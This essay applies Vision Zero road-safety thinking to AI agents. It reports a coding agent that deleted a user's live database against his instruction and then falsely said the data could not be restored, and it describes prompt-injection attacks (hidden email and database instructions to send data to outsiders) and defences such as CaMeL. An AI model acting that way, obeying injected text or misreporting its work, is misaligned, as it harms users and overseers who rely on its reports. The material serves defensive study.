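The Netherlands and Sweden turned this thinking into national policy. According to *Road Safety Thematic Report* (Aarts, 2023), the Dutch announced their programme, Sustainable Safety, in 1992 and began it nationally in 1997. They sorted nearly all their roads by function and greatly expanded the areas with limits of 30 km/h in towns and 60 km/h in the countryside. *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (International Transport Forum, 2016) explains that both countries acted when they did because, after decades of cutting deaths, they were no longer making much progress through education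 and enforcement. The idea of designing around human failings was already familiar from workplace safety.

In Sweden the change began in January 1995, as Claes Tingvall recalls in the same handbook. The infrastructure minister asked Tingvall, then the road administration's safety director, how many road deaths the country should aim for in the long term, and he answered "zero". That evening his boss told him that a safety director who talked like that shouldn't expect to stay long. Tingvall admits that his account isn't objective, but parliament did adopt Vision Zero in 1997.

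Vision Zero also narrowed what officials counted to deaths and injuries that cause a lasting loss of health. Sweden's previous goals, from 1982, included a steady fall in the total number of people killed and injured. In theory, the country could have met that goal even if deaths rose, as long as minor injuries fell by more.

### What a crash does to the body

A car's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. A 1,500 kg car has about 52 kilojoules at 30 km/h and 145 at 50 km/h, so a two-thirds increase in speed multiplies its energy by 2.8. The Swedish road administration commissioned the artist Karl Jilg to draw speed as height, which makes the difference easier to picture. Hitting something solid at 30 km/h is like falling 3.5 metres, and at 50 km/h it is like falling almost 10.

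Only part of a car's energy goes into the person it hits, so researchers often use delta-v, the change in a person's or vehicle's velocity during the crash, which is the best predictor of how badly people are hurt. *Determining Safe Speeds* (Road Safety Foundation, 2025) gives three examples. When a car hits a pedestrian, the car barely slows down, while the pedestrian's speed changes by almost the full speed of the car. If the same car drives into the side of a stationary lorry, the lorry hardly moves and the car loses nearly all its speed. If it hits an identical parked car at 40 mph, each car's speed changes by about 20 mph.

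Designers can therefore make a crash less harmful by lowering the speed, changing the angle of impact, keeping heavy vehicles away from light ones, or spreading the change in speed over a longer time with a crumpling bonnet or a barrier that gives way. Tingvall estimates that one second of hard braking before impact cuts speed by about 36 km/h, roughly as much as seat belts and stronger car bodies have added to the speed that people can survive.

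### How fast is survivable?

Tingvall and Haworth published the best-known set of limits in 1999. They proposed 30 km/h where cars could hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where one car could hit another from the side, and 70 km/h where cars could meet head-on. They assumed that cars would be as safe as the best designs then available, and that everyone would wear a seat belt.

These numbers had less evidence behind them than their later influence suggests. In *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, Tingvall, Rizzi, Boström and colleagues conceded that no data had existed to validate them at the time. Planners later relied on risk curves published in 2005 by Per Wramborg, another Swede, which pointed to the same limits. The Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, found serious problems with those curves. They covered only deaths, although a Safe System is also meant to prevent serious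 injuries, and they left out lorries and motorcycles. It is also unclear whether the speeds in them were impact speeds or delta-v.

Most researchers now call a speed safe if a crash at that speed carries no more than a 10% risk of death or serious injury (at least 3 on a six-point medical scale). They chose 10% partly because they have too few cases to estimate smaller risks reliably. No vehicle speed would reduce the risk to zero, since a pedestrian can break a hip just by falling over.

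With this threshold, *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016) arrived at a limit of about 20 km/h for pedestrians. Its limits for cars were a delta-v of 20 km/h in a side impact on the occupant's side and 30 km/h in a head-on crash. Much of the drop from 50 km/h to the side-impact figure comes from the units. When a car hits the side of another car of equal weight, each car's delta-v is half the striking car's speed, so the limit corresponds to about 40 km/h on the road. The head-on figure is a real reduction, because when equal cars collide at equal speeds, each car's delta-v equals its travel speed.

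Other researchers got much higher numbers for people in cars. In 2024 Nils Lubbe and colleagues at Autoliv, a maker of airbags and seat belts, analysed German crashes and found a 10% risk at 70 to 75 km/h, but they included only people wearing seat belts in cars with good safety ratings. The Road Safety Foundation asked nine experts to reconcile the studies for British roads, where the cars are more mixed. The table gives their answers in km/h, beside the original proposals and a forecast by Rizzi and colleagues.

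| What could happen on the road | Tingvall and Haworth, 1999 | Road Safety Foundation, 2025 | Rizzi and colleagues, for 2030-model cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 | 32, or 16 near places such as schools | 40 with clear sightlines, 5–7 in pedestrian areas |
| A car hits another from the side | 50 | 48 | 40–60 |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 | 48 | 50–80 |
| None of these | 100 or more | No single figure | 100 or more |

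The original figures for pedestrians and side impacts have held up fairly well, though the pedestrian figure may be a little high. The head-on figure was much too high for the cars now on British roads. Where lorries mix with cars, the experts wanted speeds of no more than 32 km/h at junctions and on roads without a central barrier. Age also matters. Lubbe's group found that a 37-year-old motorcyclist reached the 10% threshold at a closing speed of 48 km/h, and a 65-year-old at about 30 km/h.

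Rizzi and colleagues treat any impact with a pedestrian as unacceptable, because even a slow one can knock a person to the ground. They still allow cars to travel at 40 km/h on ordinary city streets, because they expect a 2030 car to brake in time. They also assume that the car will prevent its driver from going too fast to stop within the range of its sensors. These are forecasts by a panel of experts, not measurements, and the panel expected older cars to remain on Swedish roads until about 2050.

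### How a roundabout makes crashes milder

Tingvall traces his change of mind to a talk about roundabouts that he overheard just before he met the minister. The speaker had found that roundabouts cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90% compared with an ordinary junction, but did little to reduce minor injuries. Tingvall realized that most of the benefit came from making crashes milder.

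Suppose a driver misses a red light at a crossroads and hits a car coming from the side, with both cars travelling at 50 km/h. The cars meet at a right angle, so their speed relative to each other is about 71 km/h. If they weigh the same, and crumple and move off together, each has a delta-v of about 35 km/h.

At a roundabout, the central island forces drivers to slow down and turn. A driver who fails to give way might hit a circulating car at 30 km/h and an angle of 30 degrees. The relative speed is about 16 km/h, and each car's delta-v is about 8 km/h. The crash has roughly one-twentieth as much energy available to damage cars and people as a right-angle crash at 50 km/h caused by the same mistake. The lower speed accounts for a factor of 2.8 and the shallower angle for a factor of 7.5, so the angle matters more in this example.

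Evaluations of real roundabouts support this reasoning:

| | Roundabouts | All crashes | Serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 332 | Down 27% | Injuries down 60%, deaths down 87% |
| Wisconsin | 56 | Up 27% | Fatal and injury crashes down 30% |
| Minnesota | 144 | Varied greatly by layout | Fatal crash rate down 86%, serious-injury crash rate down 83% |
| North Dakota | 12 | Down 36% | Fatal and serious-injury crashes down 59% |

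The Danish figures, from Trafitec's *Sikkerhedseffekter af rundkørsler* (2023), are among the most reliable. Authorities tend to rebuild a junction after a few bad years, and its record would probably have improved somewhat even without the rebuilding. Trafitec corrected for this and for the general trend in road safety. Leuer (2017), in *A Study of the Traffic Safety at Roundabouts in Minnesota*, only compared crash rates before and after construction, so the reductions he reports may be too large. The best overall estimate is probably from *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017), which combined 44 studies and found reductions of about 65% in fatal crashes and 40% in injury crashes.

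Roundabouts increase the total number of crashes in some places but not in others. In Denmark, even crashes that damaged only vehicles fell by 16%, and InTransition's *North Dakota Highway Roundabouts Reduced Crashes* also describes a fall in the total. The 44 studies were inconclusive on damage-only crashes.

Wisconsin is the best example of an increase in total crashes. Wisconsin Traffic Operations and Safety Laboratory's *Safety Evaluation of Wisconsin Roundabouts* (2016) compared the crashes at each roundabout with an estimate of how many there would have been had the old junction stayed. Together, the 56 sites had 81 fewer crashes that hurt or killed someone and 287 more in which nobody was hurt. Three sites accounted for over half of the overall increase. Total crashes rose by 4% at single-lane roundabouts and 37% at larger ones, but fell by 9% in rural areas.

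The number of lanes mattered in Minnesota too. Leuer counted 0.32 crashes per million vehicles at single-lane roundabouts and 2.18 at those with two full lanes throughout, but the two-lane roundabouts had no fatal or serious-injury crashes. There were only six of them, so this could be luck, but it fits Tingvall and Haworth's point that a safe junction might have more accidents. The state still repainted two of its busiest roundabouts to remove some lanes, because drivers kept crashing and complaining.

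In Wisconsin, about three and a half more cars were dented for each injury or fatal crash avoided, which is a good trade if the aim is to prevent lasting harm rather than to limit repair bills. Cyclists may gain less than people in cars. Jensen (2017), in *Safe roundabouts for cyclists*, studied 255 Danish single-lane roundabouts and found that their effect on cyclists' safety depended heavily on the speed limits on the approach roads. According to Trafitec's *Rundkørsler sikkerhed og cyklister* (2023), the safest layout for cyclists seems to be a separate cycle path where they give way, and the least safe is a cycle lane painted around the outer edge.

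### Who has to act when drivers fail

Under Vision Zero, designers have the final duty to prevent deaths when road users break the rules. Belin's list of designers includes carmakers, road authorities, haulage firms, taxi companies and any other organization that uses the roads professionally.

Designing roads so that mistakes do not kill makes no difference to whether a drunk driver is guilty. After the same crash, a court can decide who broke the law while a designer works out what would stop the next drunk driver from killing someone. In the 1990s the Swedish road administration began to investigate every fatal crash in the country, looking for anything it could have done itself to prevent the death.

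Its staff didn't always welcome this. Tingvall describes a crash outside Stockholm in which five young people died when their car, which had probably skidded on water, hit the concrete foundation of a lamp post. The regional director wanted to put back an identical foundation, because leaving it out would mean admitting that the administration was to blame. Tingvall opposed this, and the administration dropped the plan. The director's reaction shows how hard it is to keep the two kinds of responsibility separate, and people who think that fixing a hazard means admitting blame have a reason not to fix it.

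The designers' duty is also weaker in practice than it sounds. Two Swedish government inquiries proposed making it legally binding, but very little of their proposals reached parliament. Tingvall now thinks ethical guidelines were not enough and suggests a legal duty of care. He also complains that politicians still set speed limits, which he considers a technical matter, like the maximum load on a bridge.

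He is only half right about that. Engineers can measure how risk rises with speed, but not how much risk is acceptable. Rizzi and colleagues cite American data in which a head-on crash carries a 10% risk of serious injury at 53 km/h and a 1% risk at 28 km/h. Choosing the 1% threshold over the 10% one would nearly halve the speed limit, and neither physics nor medicine can determine which is right. Bridge engineers also work to a level of safety that somebody chose.

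### May a society trade lives for time?

Vision Zero's most disputed principle is that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the ..." Transport planners had traditionally put a price on deaths, injuries and travel time, and built whatever gave the most benefit for its cost. A slightly more dangerous road could be worth building if it saved enough people a few minutes a day. Tingvall and Haworth rejected this trade-off, arguing that people may travel only as fast as the road and the vehicles make safe. Raising speeds then means paying for a safer road, for instance one with a barrier down the middle.

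Economists immediately objected to Vision Zero. Sweden's transport research institute said it would use society's resources badly, and in 1999 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik asked whether injury prevention could go too far. As Tingvall recounts the argument, each further life becomes more expensive to save as deaths approach zero, because planners use up the cheap measures first. A country that keeps paying will have less money for everything else, including other ways of saving lives, so it could end up with fewer road deaths but more deaths overall.

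Tingvall replies that other industries already accept the principle. An employer may not risk workers' lives for profit, however large. He also denies that people freely accept the danger of the roads, since most have no other way to get to work or school. Finally, he says the economists got the costs wrong. Sweden's safety investments cost 3 billion kronor for each life saved per year in 1995, but only 300 million five years later, because engineers had found better methods.

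The point about costs is useful, but it doesn't refute the economists, who weigh costs against benefits and so would also favor saving lives at a tenth of the price. The figures show that planners had overlooked some cheap measures, but not that the last few deaths will also be cheap to prevent.

The comparison with employers is stronger. Most people would be appalled by a factory owner who removed a machine guard after calculating that the extra output was worth one dead worker. But even good employers limit their spending, and some accept dangers that would be enormously expensive to reduce. Forbidding the exchange of lives for other benefits also gives no guidance when there are lives on both sides, such as when the same money could buy a barrier that saves one person or an ambulance that saves three. Elvik's worry about total deaths is therefore the hardest part of the objection to answer,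 and Tingvall's replies mostly concern trades between lives and convenience.

In practice the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. One of the original Swedish rules required the best known solution, which Tingvall explains as the most effective one that the available resources allow. He has also suggested that roads should have a maximum acceptable risk, as railways do. He says the railway standard, a one in a million lifetime risk of death, would leave about five road deaths a year in the European Union instead of 25,000. That limit is extremely strict, but economists could still discuss the cheapest way to meet it. Vision Zero does not, however, allow a planner to reach an affordable level of safety and then treat the remaining deaths as a fair exchange for faster journeys.

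### Removing a dilemma before it happens

Road design can sometimes remove a forced choice. In November 2025, Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* discussed a version of Chris Gerdes's red-light case, in which an automated car can avoid a cyclist only by swerving into another car. Gerdes would not let it swerve. Streetsblog replied that the city could prevent the dilemma by putting the cyclist in a protected lane that no car can physically enter.

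Protected bicycle lanes fit Vision Zero's way of thinking, but they would not remove Gerdes's dilemma. A protected lane separates cars and bicycles along a street, so it removes dilemmas in which a car might swerve into a cyclist riding beside it. Gerdes's cyclist runs a red light and is in the middle of a junction, where the two routes have to cross. To remove that dilemma, the city would need a bridge, an underpass, or a junction that makes everyone slow down.

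Such building work takes years. For roads that can't be rebuilt soon, Tingvall and Haworth propose lowering the speed, which a council can do much faster. Suppose an automated car needs half a second to reach full braking and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. A cyclist appears 15 metres ahead. At 30 km/h the car stops after about 8.5 metres and has no reason to swerve. At 50 km/h it would need 19 metres to stop, so it hits the cyclist at about 29 km/h unless it swerves.

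Streetsblog also recommends emergency braking for cases where there is no time to redesign anything, and notes that it works best at low speeds. If the cyclist appears only 5 metres ahead, even the slower car can't stop. It is then too late to improve the street, and the car has to follow whatever rule its designers gave it, such as braking hard and staying in its lane. The slower car will hit the cyclist at about 27 km/h, while the faster car would still be going 50 km/h. Lubbe's group estimated that a typical cyclist has a 10% risk of serious injury at 44 km/h, though other researchers put that speed as low as 20 km/h. A mistake by the slower car or the cyclist is therefore much less likely to kill anyone.

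## The case for designing the system around AI

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Haddon could attribute every road injury to energy, which gave designers a quantity to measure and limit. But an AI agent can do damage with almost no energy, for example by deleting a client's records. The engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) anticipated this problem in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. She noted that most accident models assumed an uncontrolled release of energy, but people who depend on information systems can suffer serious losses because information is missing or wrong.

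Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a pioneer of system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and organisations. Its practitioners begin with the losses they can't accept, such as a death, a wrecked spacecraft or the destruction of a client's only records. They work backwards to the hazards, states of the system that can lead to a loss but haven't yet done so. If possible, they redesign the system so that the hazard never arises. Otherwise they add controls that bring the system back to a safe state.

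One hazard is that the agent has permission to delete the only copy of a file. The agent might work perfectly for a year with that permission, so an engineer who looks for failures won't notice the problem until the records are gone. Looking for hazards would let the engineer fix it on the first day.

Some accidents happen even though every part does its job. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the mistake was in how the designers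 had fitted the two together.

Safety engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how a system's parts interact and can't be found by inspecting them one at a time. A traffic jam is emergent in the same sense, because it comes from the way cars affect each other's movement.

Even when somebody makes a mistake, identifying it may explain little about the accident. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines plane near Cali, Colombia, tried to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo by typing R into the flight computer. His chart used R for Rozo, but the computer used it for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the keystroke led to the wrong turn. For example, the pilot didn't check the new course, the computer didn't warn him that he had picked a distant beacon, the airline hadn't taught its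 crews about duplicate codes, and no international standard required charts and computers to agree. Each explanation is enough to account for the turn. An investigator who considers only the pilot's mistake will recommend more careful pilots, rather than changes to the computer, the training or the standards.

Suppose a firm's AI agent sends a contract to the wrong Anna. The agent's developer could train it to be more careful with names. The firm could also add each Anna's employer to the address book, or set the mail program to hold contracts for ten minutes before sending them. These changes would also protect clients when a hurried secretary makes the same mistake.

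The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which Leveson calls the worst industrial accident in history, happened after a worker left out a metal disk while washing some pipes. She argues that something else would have set off the disaster if the worker had remembered the disk, because the plant's owners had already cut its refrigeration, maintenance and staff. Nobody can prove this, but a similar leak the year before makes her claim believable.

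### Safety and reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and argues that neither property implies the other. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a machine that often breaks down can be safe if it always stops in a harmless state.

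Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, used this distinction in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) to criticize the first full International AI Safety Report, the predecessor of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. He objected that the report mostly equated safety with reliable model outputs. He thinks reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A government that wants to persecute a minority will do more harm with an accurate facial recognition system than with a poor one. Weather models often make wrong predictions, but aviation copes because crews get updated measurements and know how to react to sudden changes.

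The criticism is a little unfair. The report's definition of safety also mentioned nefarious use and costly malfunctions, as Dobbe acknowledges, and the report recommended system safety approaches, though not in its summary. His stronger point is that designers should first decide what must never happen where people will use the AI, and only then work out what this requires of the model. In a hospital, the rule might be that no patient ever receives a lethal dose of a drug. That rule applies to a model that suggests doses, but also to the pump, which can be limited to delivering a fixed amount whatever the model suggests.

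Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can state the safety requirements of a product meant for every setting. He suggests that simpler, specialized models may often be the better choice where lives are at stake. His argument supports the weaker conclusion that a developer can't certify a general-purpose model as safe for all uses. Factories use the same type of electric motor in lifts, fans and saws, and the designer of each machine adds the guards it needs. Similarly, a hospital might use a general-purpose model safely inside a system with the right limits.

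Dobbe could answer that a motor is much easier to understand. He cites Leveson's "curse of flexibility": software has no physical limits, so people keep adding to it until nobody knows what it should do, or even what it shouldn't. That is a good reason to put the limits outside the model, in parts simple enough to check.

### The organisation is part of the system

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI companies treat good scores as evidence of safety, much as carmakers once blamed crashes on individual drivers. The title adapts Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart, such as sick and healthy patients. The researchers count alignment, benchmarks, filters and most red teaming (attempts to provoke a model into misbehaving) as work on components. They accept that this work is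 necessary but deny that it can show that a system is safe.

Two medical examples show the gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a model used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were and decide who needed extra care. Because American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves reflected the unequal spending.

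Kroll and colleagues also count managers, deadlines and incentives as parts of the system. Boeing's managers, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX and told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. When the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, it changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

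Companies often promise that a human will check what an AI system does. Kroll and colleagues are suspicious of such promises because people who only watch a machine become complacent and lose track of what is happening. After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognize her. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame the way a car's bonnet absorbs a crash. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests from an AI agent could easily end up in the same position on the 201st. Dobbe's pilots are a better safeguard because they fly the plane themselves.

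Kroll and colleagues' most practical example is the error budget used by site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. The engineers and their managers agree in advance on how much failure to allow. A service that must work 99.9% of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up those minutes, it delays new features until the service is stable again. Managers can often overrule the delay, but they must explain their decision afterwards. An AI company could set a similar budget for files wrongly deleted by its agents. However, Kroll and colleagues warn that a budget accepts some failure, whereas safety engineers try to prevent the defined losses altogether.

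Their evidence for the organisational factors is weaker than the evidence for roundabouts. Most of it comes from investigations of famous disasters, and plenty of companies with rushed staff and bosses who dislike bad news have never had one. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much danger each factor adds or how much a remedy removes. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Experiments with an appointed devil's advocate, they note, found limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere, and nobody has properly tested whether documentation reduces risk.

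They also reject studying risks "from AI", which treats AI as a disaster in itself, because they think it distracts from how real systems fail. System safety doesn't require that position. Leveson herself argues that as single accidents become more destructive, engineers have to prevent the first one and can't rely on learning from it. People who prioritize catastrophic risks believe something similar.

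### Resilience outside the AI companies

Hospitals, banks and power companies can also prepare for AI systems that they didn't build and can't inspect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one of them. They say the most neglected defence today is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, and that it must become central.

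Proponents of designing the system around AI favor this approach partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Even if one company aligns its own model well, a criminal can use another. A bank that phones its customers before making a large transfer has some protection against a forged email, whether a person or any model wrote it. The call also helps protect against mistakes by an honest AI agent that has misread an invoice.

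Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, so their case for resilience does not depend on the technology being weak. However, their claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is a judgment, and they made it while announcing STABL, a non-profit that will work on resilience.

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) want infrastructure operators that adopt AI to add protections now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Many are now building AI into the equipment that keeps power and water flowing, where a failure matters much more than a false fraud alert from a bank. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer people able to step in. A water company can keep its manual valves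 and the staff who know how to use them fairly cheaply today, but in ten years it might have to hire and train a new crew.

### Limiting the damage an agent can do

The same thinking leads to simple precautions for agents. A firm can give an agent narrow permissions, so that one that sorts invoices can read the invoice folder but can't open the payroll. The firm can also make actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a bin for 30 days, and keep backups under an account the agent can't reach.

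The developer can also release a new version in stages. Suppose an update contains a bug that destroys files for one user in 1,000. If the developer sends it to a million people at once, about 1,000 of them lose files. If the developer sends it to 1% of them first, about ten lose files, and the developer can stop the release if someone notices the problem.

These precautions sometimes conflict with the agent's job or with one another. Leveson gives the example of train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency. Similarly, an agent that can never permanently delete anything is safer, but it can't comply when a customer exercises a legal right to have their data erased. The firm then needs a separate procedure for erasure, perhaps with two people approving it.

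An accident in July 2025 shows why the precautions matter. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He wrote on social media that he had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically separate the databases that agents experiment on from the live ones.

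Lemkin's instruction could protect the data only if the agent obeyed it, whereas separating the databases helps even if the agent disobeys. The backup saved the data, but Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and given up on recovering it. People need to be able to see and use the undo function without relying on the agent that made the mistake.

Incident counts are a poor guide to how often this happens. Stanford's AI Index, using the public AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The database relies heavily on press reports, so its total can rise because more people use AI or because more journalists write about it. It also includes deepfakes and other misuse alongside malfunctions. A firm that restores a folder from a backup has no reason to tell anyone, so the database probably misses many small agent errors and many successes of good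 system design. The counts also don't include how many tasks the systems carried out, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

### What reversibility is worth

A hypothetical example can show how the precautions work. Suppose a company's agents make a mistake in 1% of 10,000 tasks, and 5% of those mistakes destroy something. That makes 100 mistakes, five of which cause permanent losses.

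| What the company does | Mistakes | Permanent losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5 |
| Halves the error rate | 50 | 2.5 |
| Makes 90% of destructive actions reversible | 100 | 0.5 |
| Both | 50 | 0.25 |

To reduce losses from five to 0.5 by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Setting up a bin and a backup is probably much easier. The agents would still make 100 mistakes, and people would spend time undoing them. The Wisconsin roundabouts involved the same tradeoff, with more dented cars but fewer people hurt.

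Recovering 90% of the destroyed files depends on people noticing every reversible deletion before the bin empties itself. If they notice only 80%, they recover 72% of the files (0.9 × 0.8), and 1.4 losses remain. Keeping deleted files for longer might therefore help more than any change to the agent. If the company gives its agents ten times as many tasks, the 0.5 losses left at 90% recovery become five again.

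An undo button also can't reverse some kinds of harm. Nobody can make a stranger forget a secret they have read, or reliably recover money that a thief has already transferred elsewhere. In those cases, the designer has to prevent the action.

### Instructions hidden in data

Theft is a serious problem for agents because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the company's accounts to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and may follow both.

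Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) instead proposes limiting what agents can do. Its central rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the strictest pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison summarizes on his blog, an agent can start actions but never sees their results. For instance, it could show the user a web page but couldn't read it, so nothing written there could mislead the agent.

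CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, allows more than this. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, CaMeL divides the work between two language models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. The first model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes the plan as a short program.
2. The second model reads the untrusted text and extracts or summarizes what the plan needs. It can't send email or use any other tool.
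3. The ordinary software runs the plan, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

If the user asks for a summary of an email, the plan contains a reading step and a summarizing step. An instruction hidden in the email to forward the accounts can't add a third step, because the model that writes the plan never receives it. The attacker may still be able to corrupt the summary, because the design protects the agent's choice of actions but doesn't ensure that what it reads is true.

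Many companies now have several agents working together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CaMeL still protects such groups of agents. The researchers gave three agents, each running CaMeL, the job of sending a summary of job applications to a colleague called Julie. A database agent fetched the applications, a coordinating agent had them summarized, and a messaging agent sent the summary. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

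The first two agents treated the applications as untrusted, as CaMeL requires. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as if it came from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and the outsider. Every agent had followed its rules, but the messaging agent, like the Mars Polar Lander's software, had responded as designed to a signal it misinterpreted.

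Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other through separate channels. They then tried 949 attacks on teams of agents built from each of five models. The first column of figures shows how many ordinary tasks the undefended teams completed when not under attack, and the other columns show how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL on each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL |
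|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded when each agent had it. That 0.2% represents about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, all of which crossed from one agent to another as the outsider's email did. A company that tested its agents separately would have missed them all. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, though with 949 attempts per model, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%.

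This protection makes the agents much less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. The drop was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with Multi-CaMeL.

Part of the reason is that the first model has to write its plan before anyone has looked at the data, so it can't adjust the plan if the data is unexpected. A user also can't tell such an agent to open a letter and follow whatever instructions are in it, because that is what an attacker wants. Losing one task in seven may be acceptable for an agent that can make payments, because a person can do the failed tasks by hand, but it would be hard to justify for an agent that only sorts holiday photographs.

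### When layers fail together

No precaution is perfect, so designers usually combine several. Suppose a company has three checks on destructive actions and each misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of destructive actions, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose each check still misses 10%, but half of those misses come from a flaw that all three share. In 5% of cases the flaw defeats every check at once, so at least 50 of the 1,000 actions get through. More generally, if each of *n* checks misses a share *m* of cases, a common flaw accounts for a share *s*, and the other misses are independent, the share that gets past all of them is:

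*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))ⁿ

With *m* at 10%, *s* at 5% and three checks, the result is 5.01%. A fourth check with the same flaw would barely change it, because the first term would stay at 5%. A fourth check that also misses 10% of cases, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the total to about 0.5%. So it is worth paying more for a different kind of check than for another copy of one the company already has.

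Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a company has three AI models review each action, but all three are versions of the same model, they are likely to misread the same sentence. Three backups are no better than one if the agent's password can delete them all. The messaging attack worked in a similar way, since all three agents ran CaMeL and shared its blind spot for text from another agent. An attacker looks for the shared flaw on purpose, so it turns up in far more than 5% of attempts.

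Kroll and colleagues make a related criticism of the popular Swiss cheese model, in which layers of defence are slices of cheese and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. They say the model treats failure as random, whereas the structure of the system often determines where the holes are. A company that cuts its safety budget makes holes in every slice at once, as the owners of the Bhopal plant did.

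Extra layers can add danger. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one failed. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the part that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. An agent with five overlapping approval systems could have the same trouble, particularly if staff learn to switch them off to get work done. Removing the agent's access to the payroll avoids this problem because it adds no new part that could fail.

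### Is the model's own conduct part of the system?

People who work on alignment can object that the model is also part of the system, and often the most important part. Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues support this objection. Without any CaMeL protection, attackers succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. On this test, replacing the older model with the newer one protected the system as well as multi-CaMeL did, without multi-CaMeL's restrictions.

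Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's perfect score. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and in larger trials, attackers who adapt to their target have broken every leading model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also resisted nearly all the attacks, but it completed so few ordinary tasks that it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. A model's test results cover only the attacks tried so far, whereas CaMeL's design prevents a hidden instruction from adding a step to its plan, whatever the instruction's wording.

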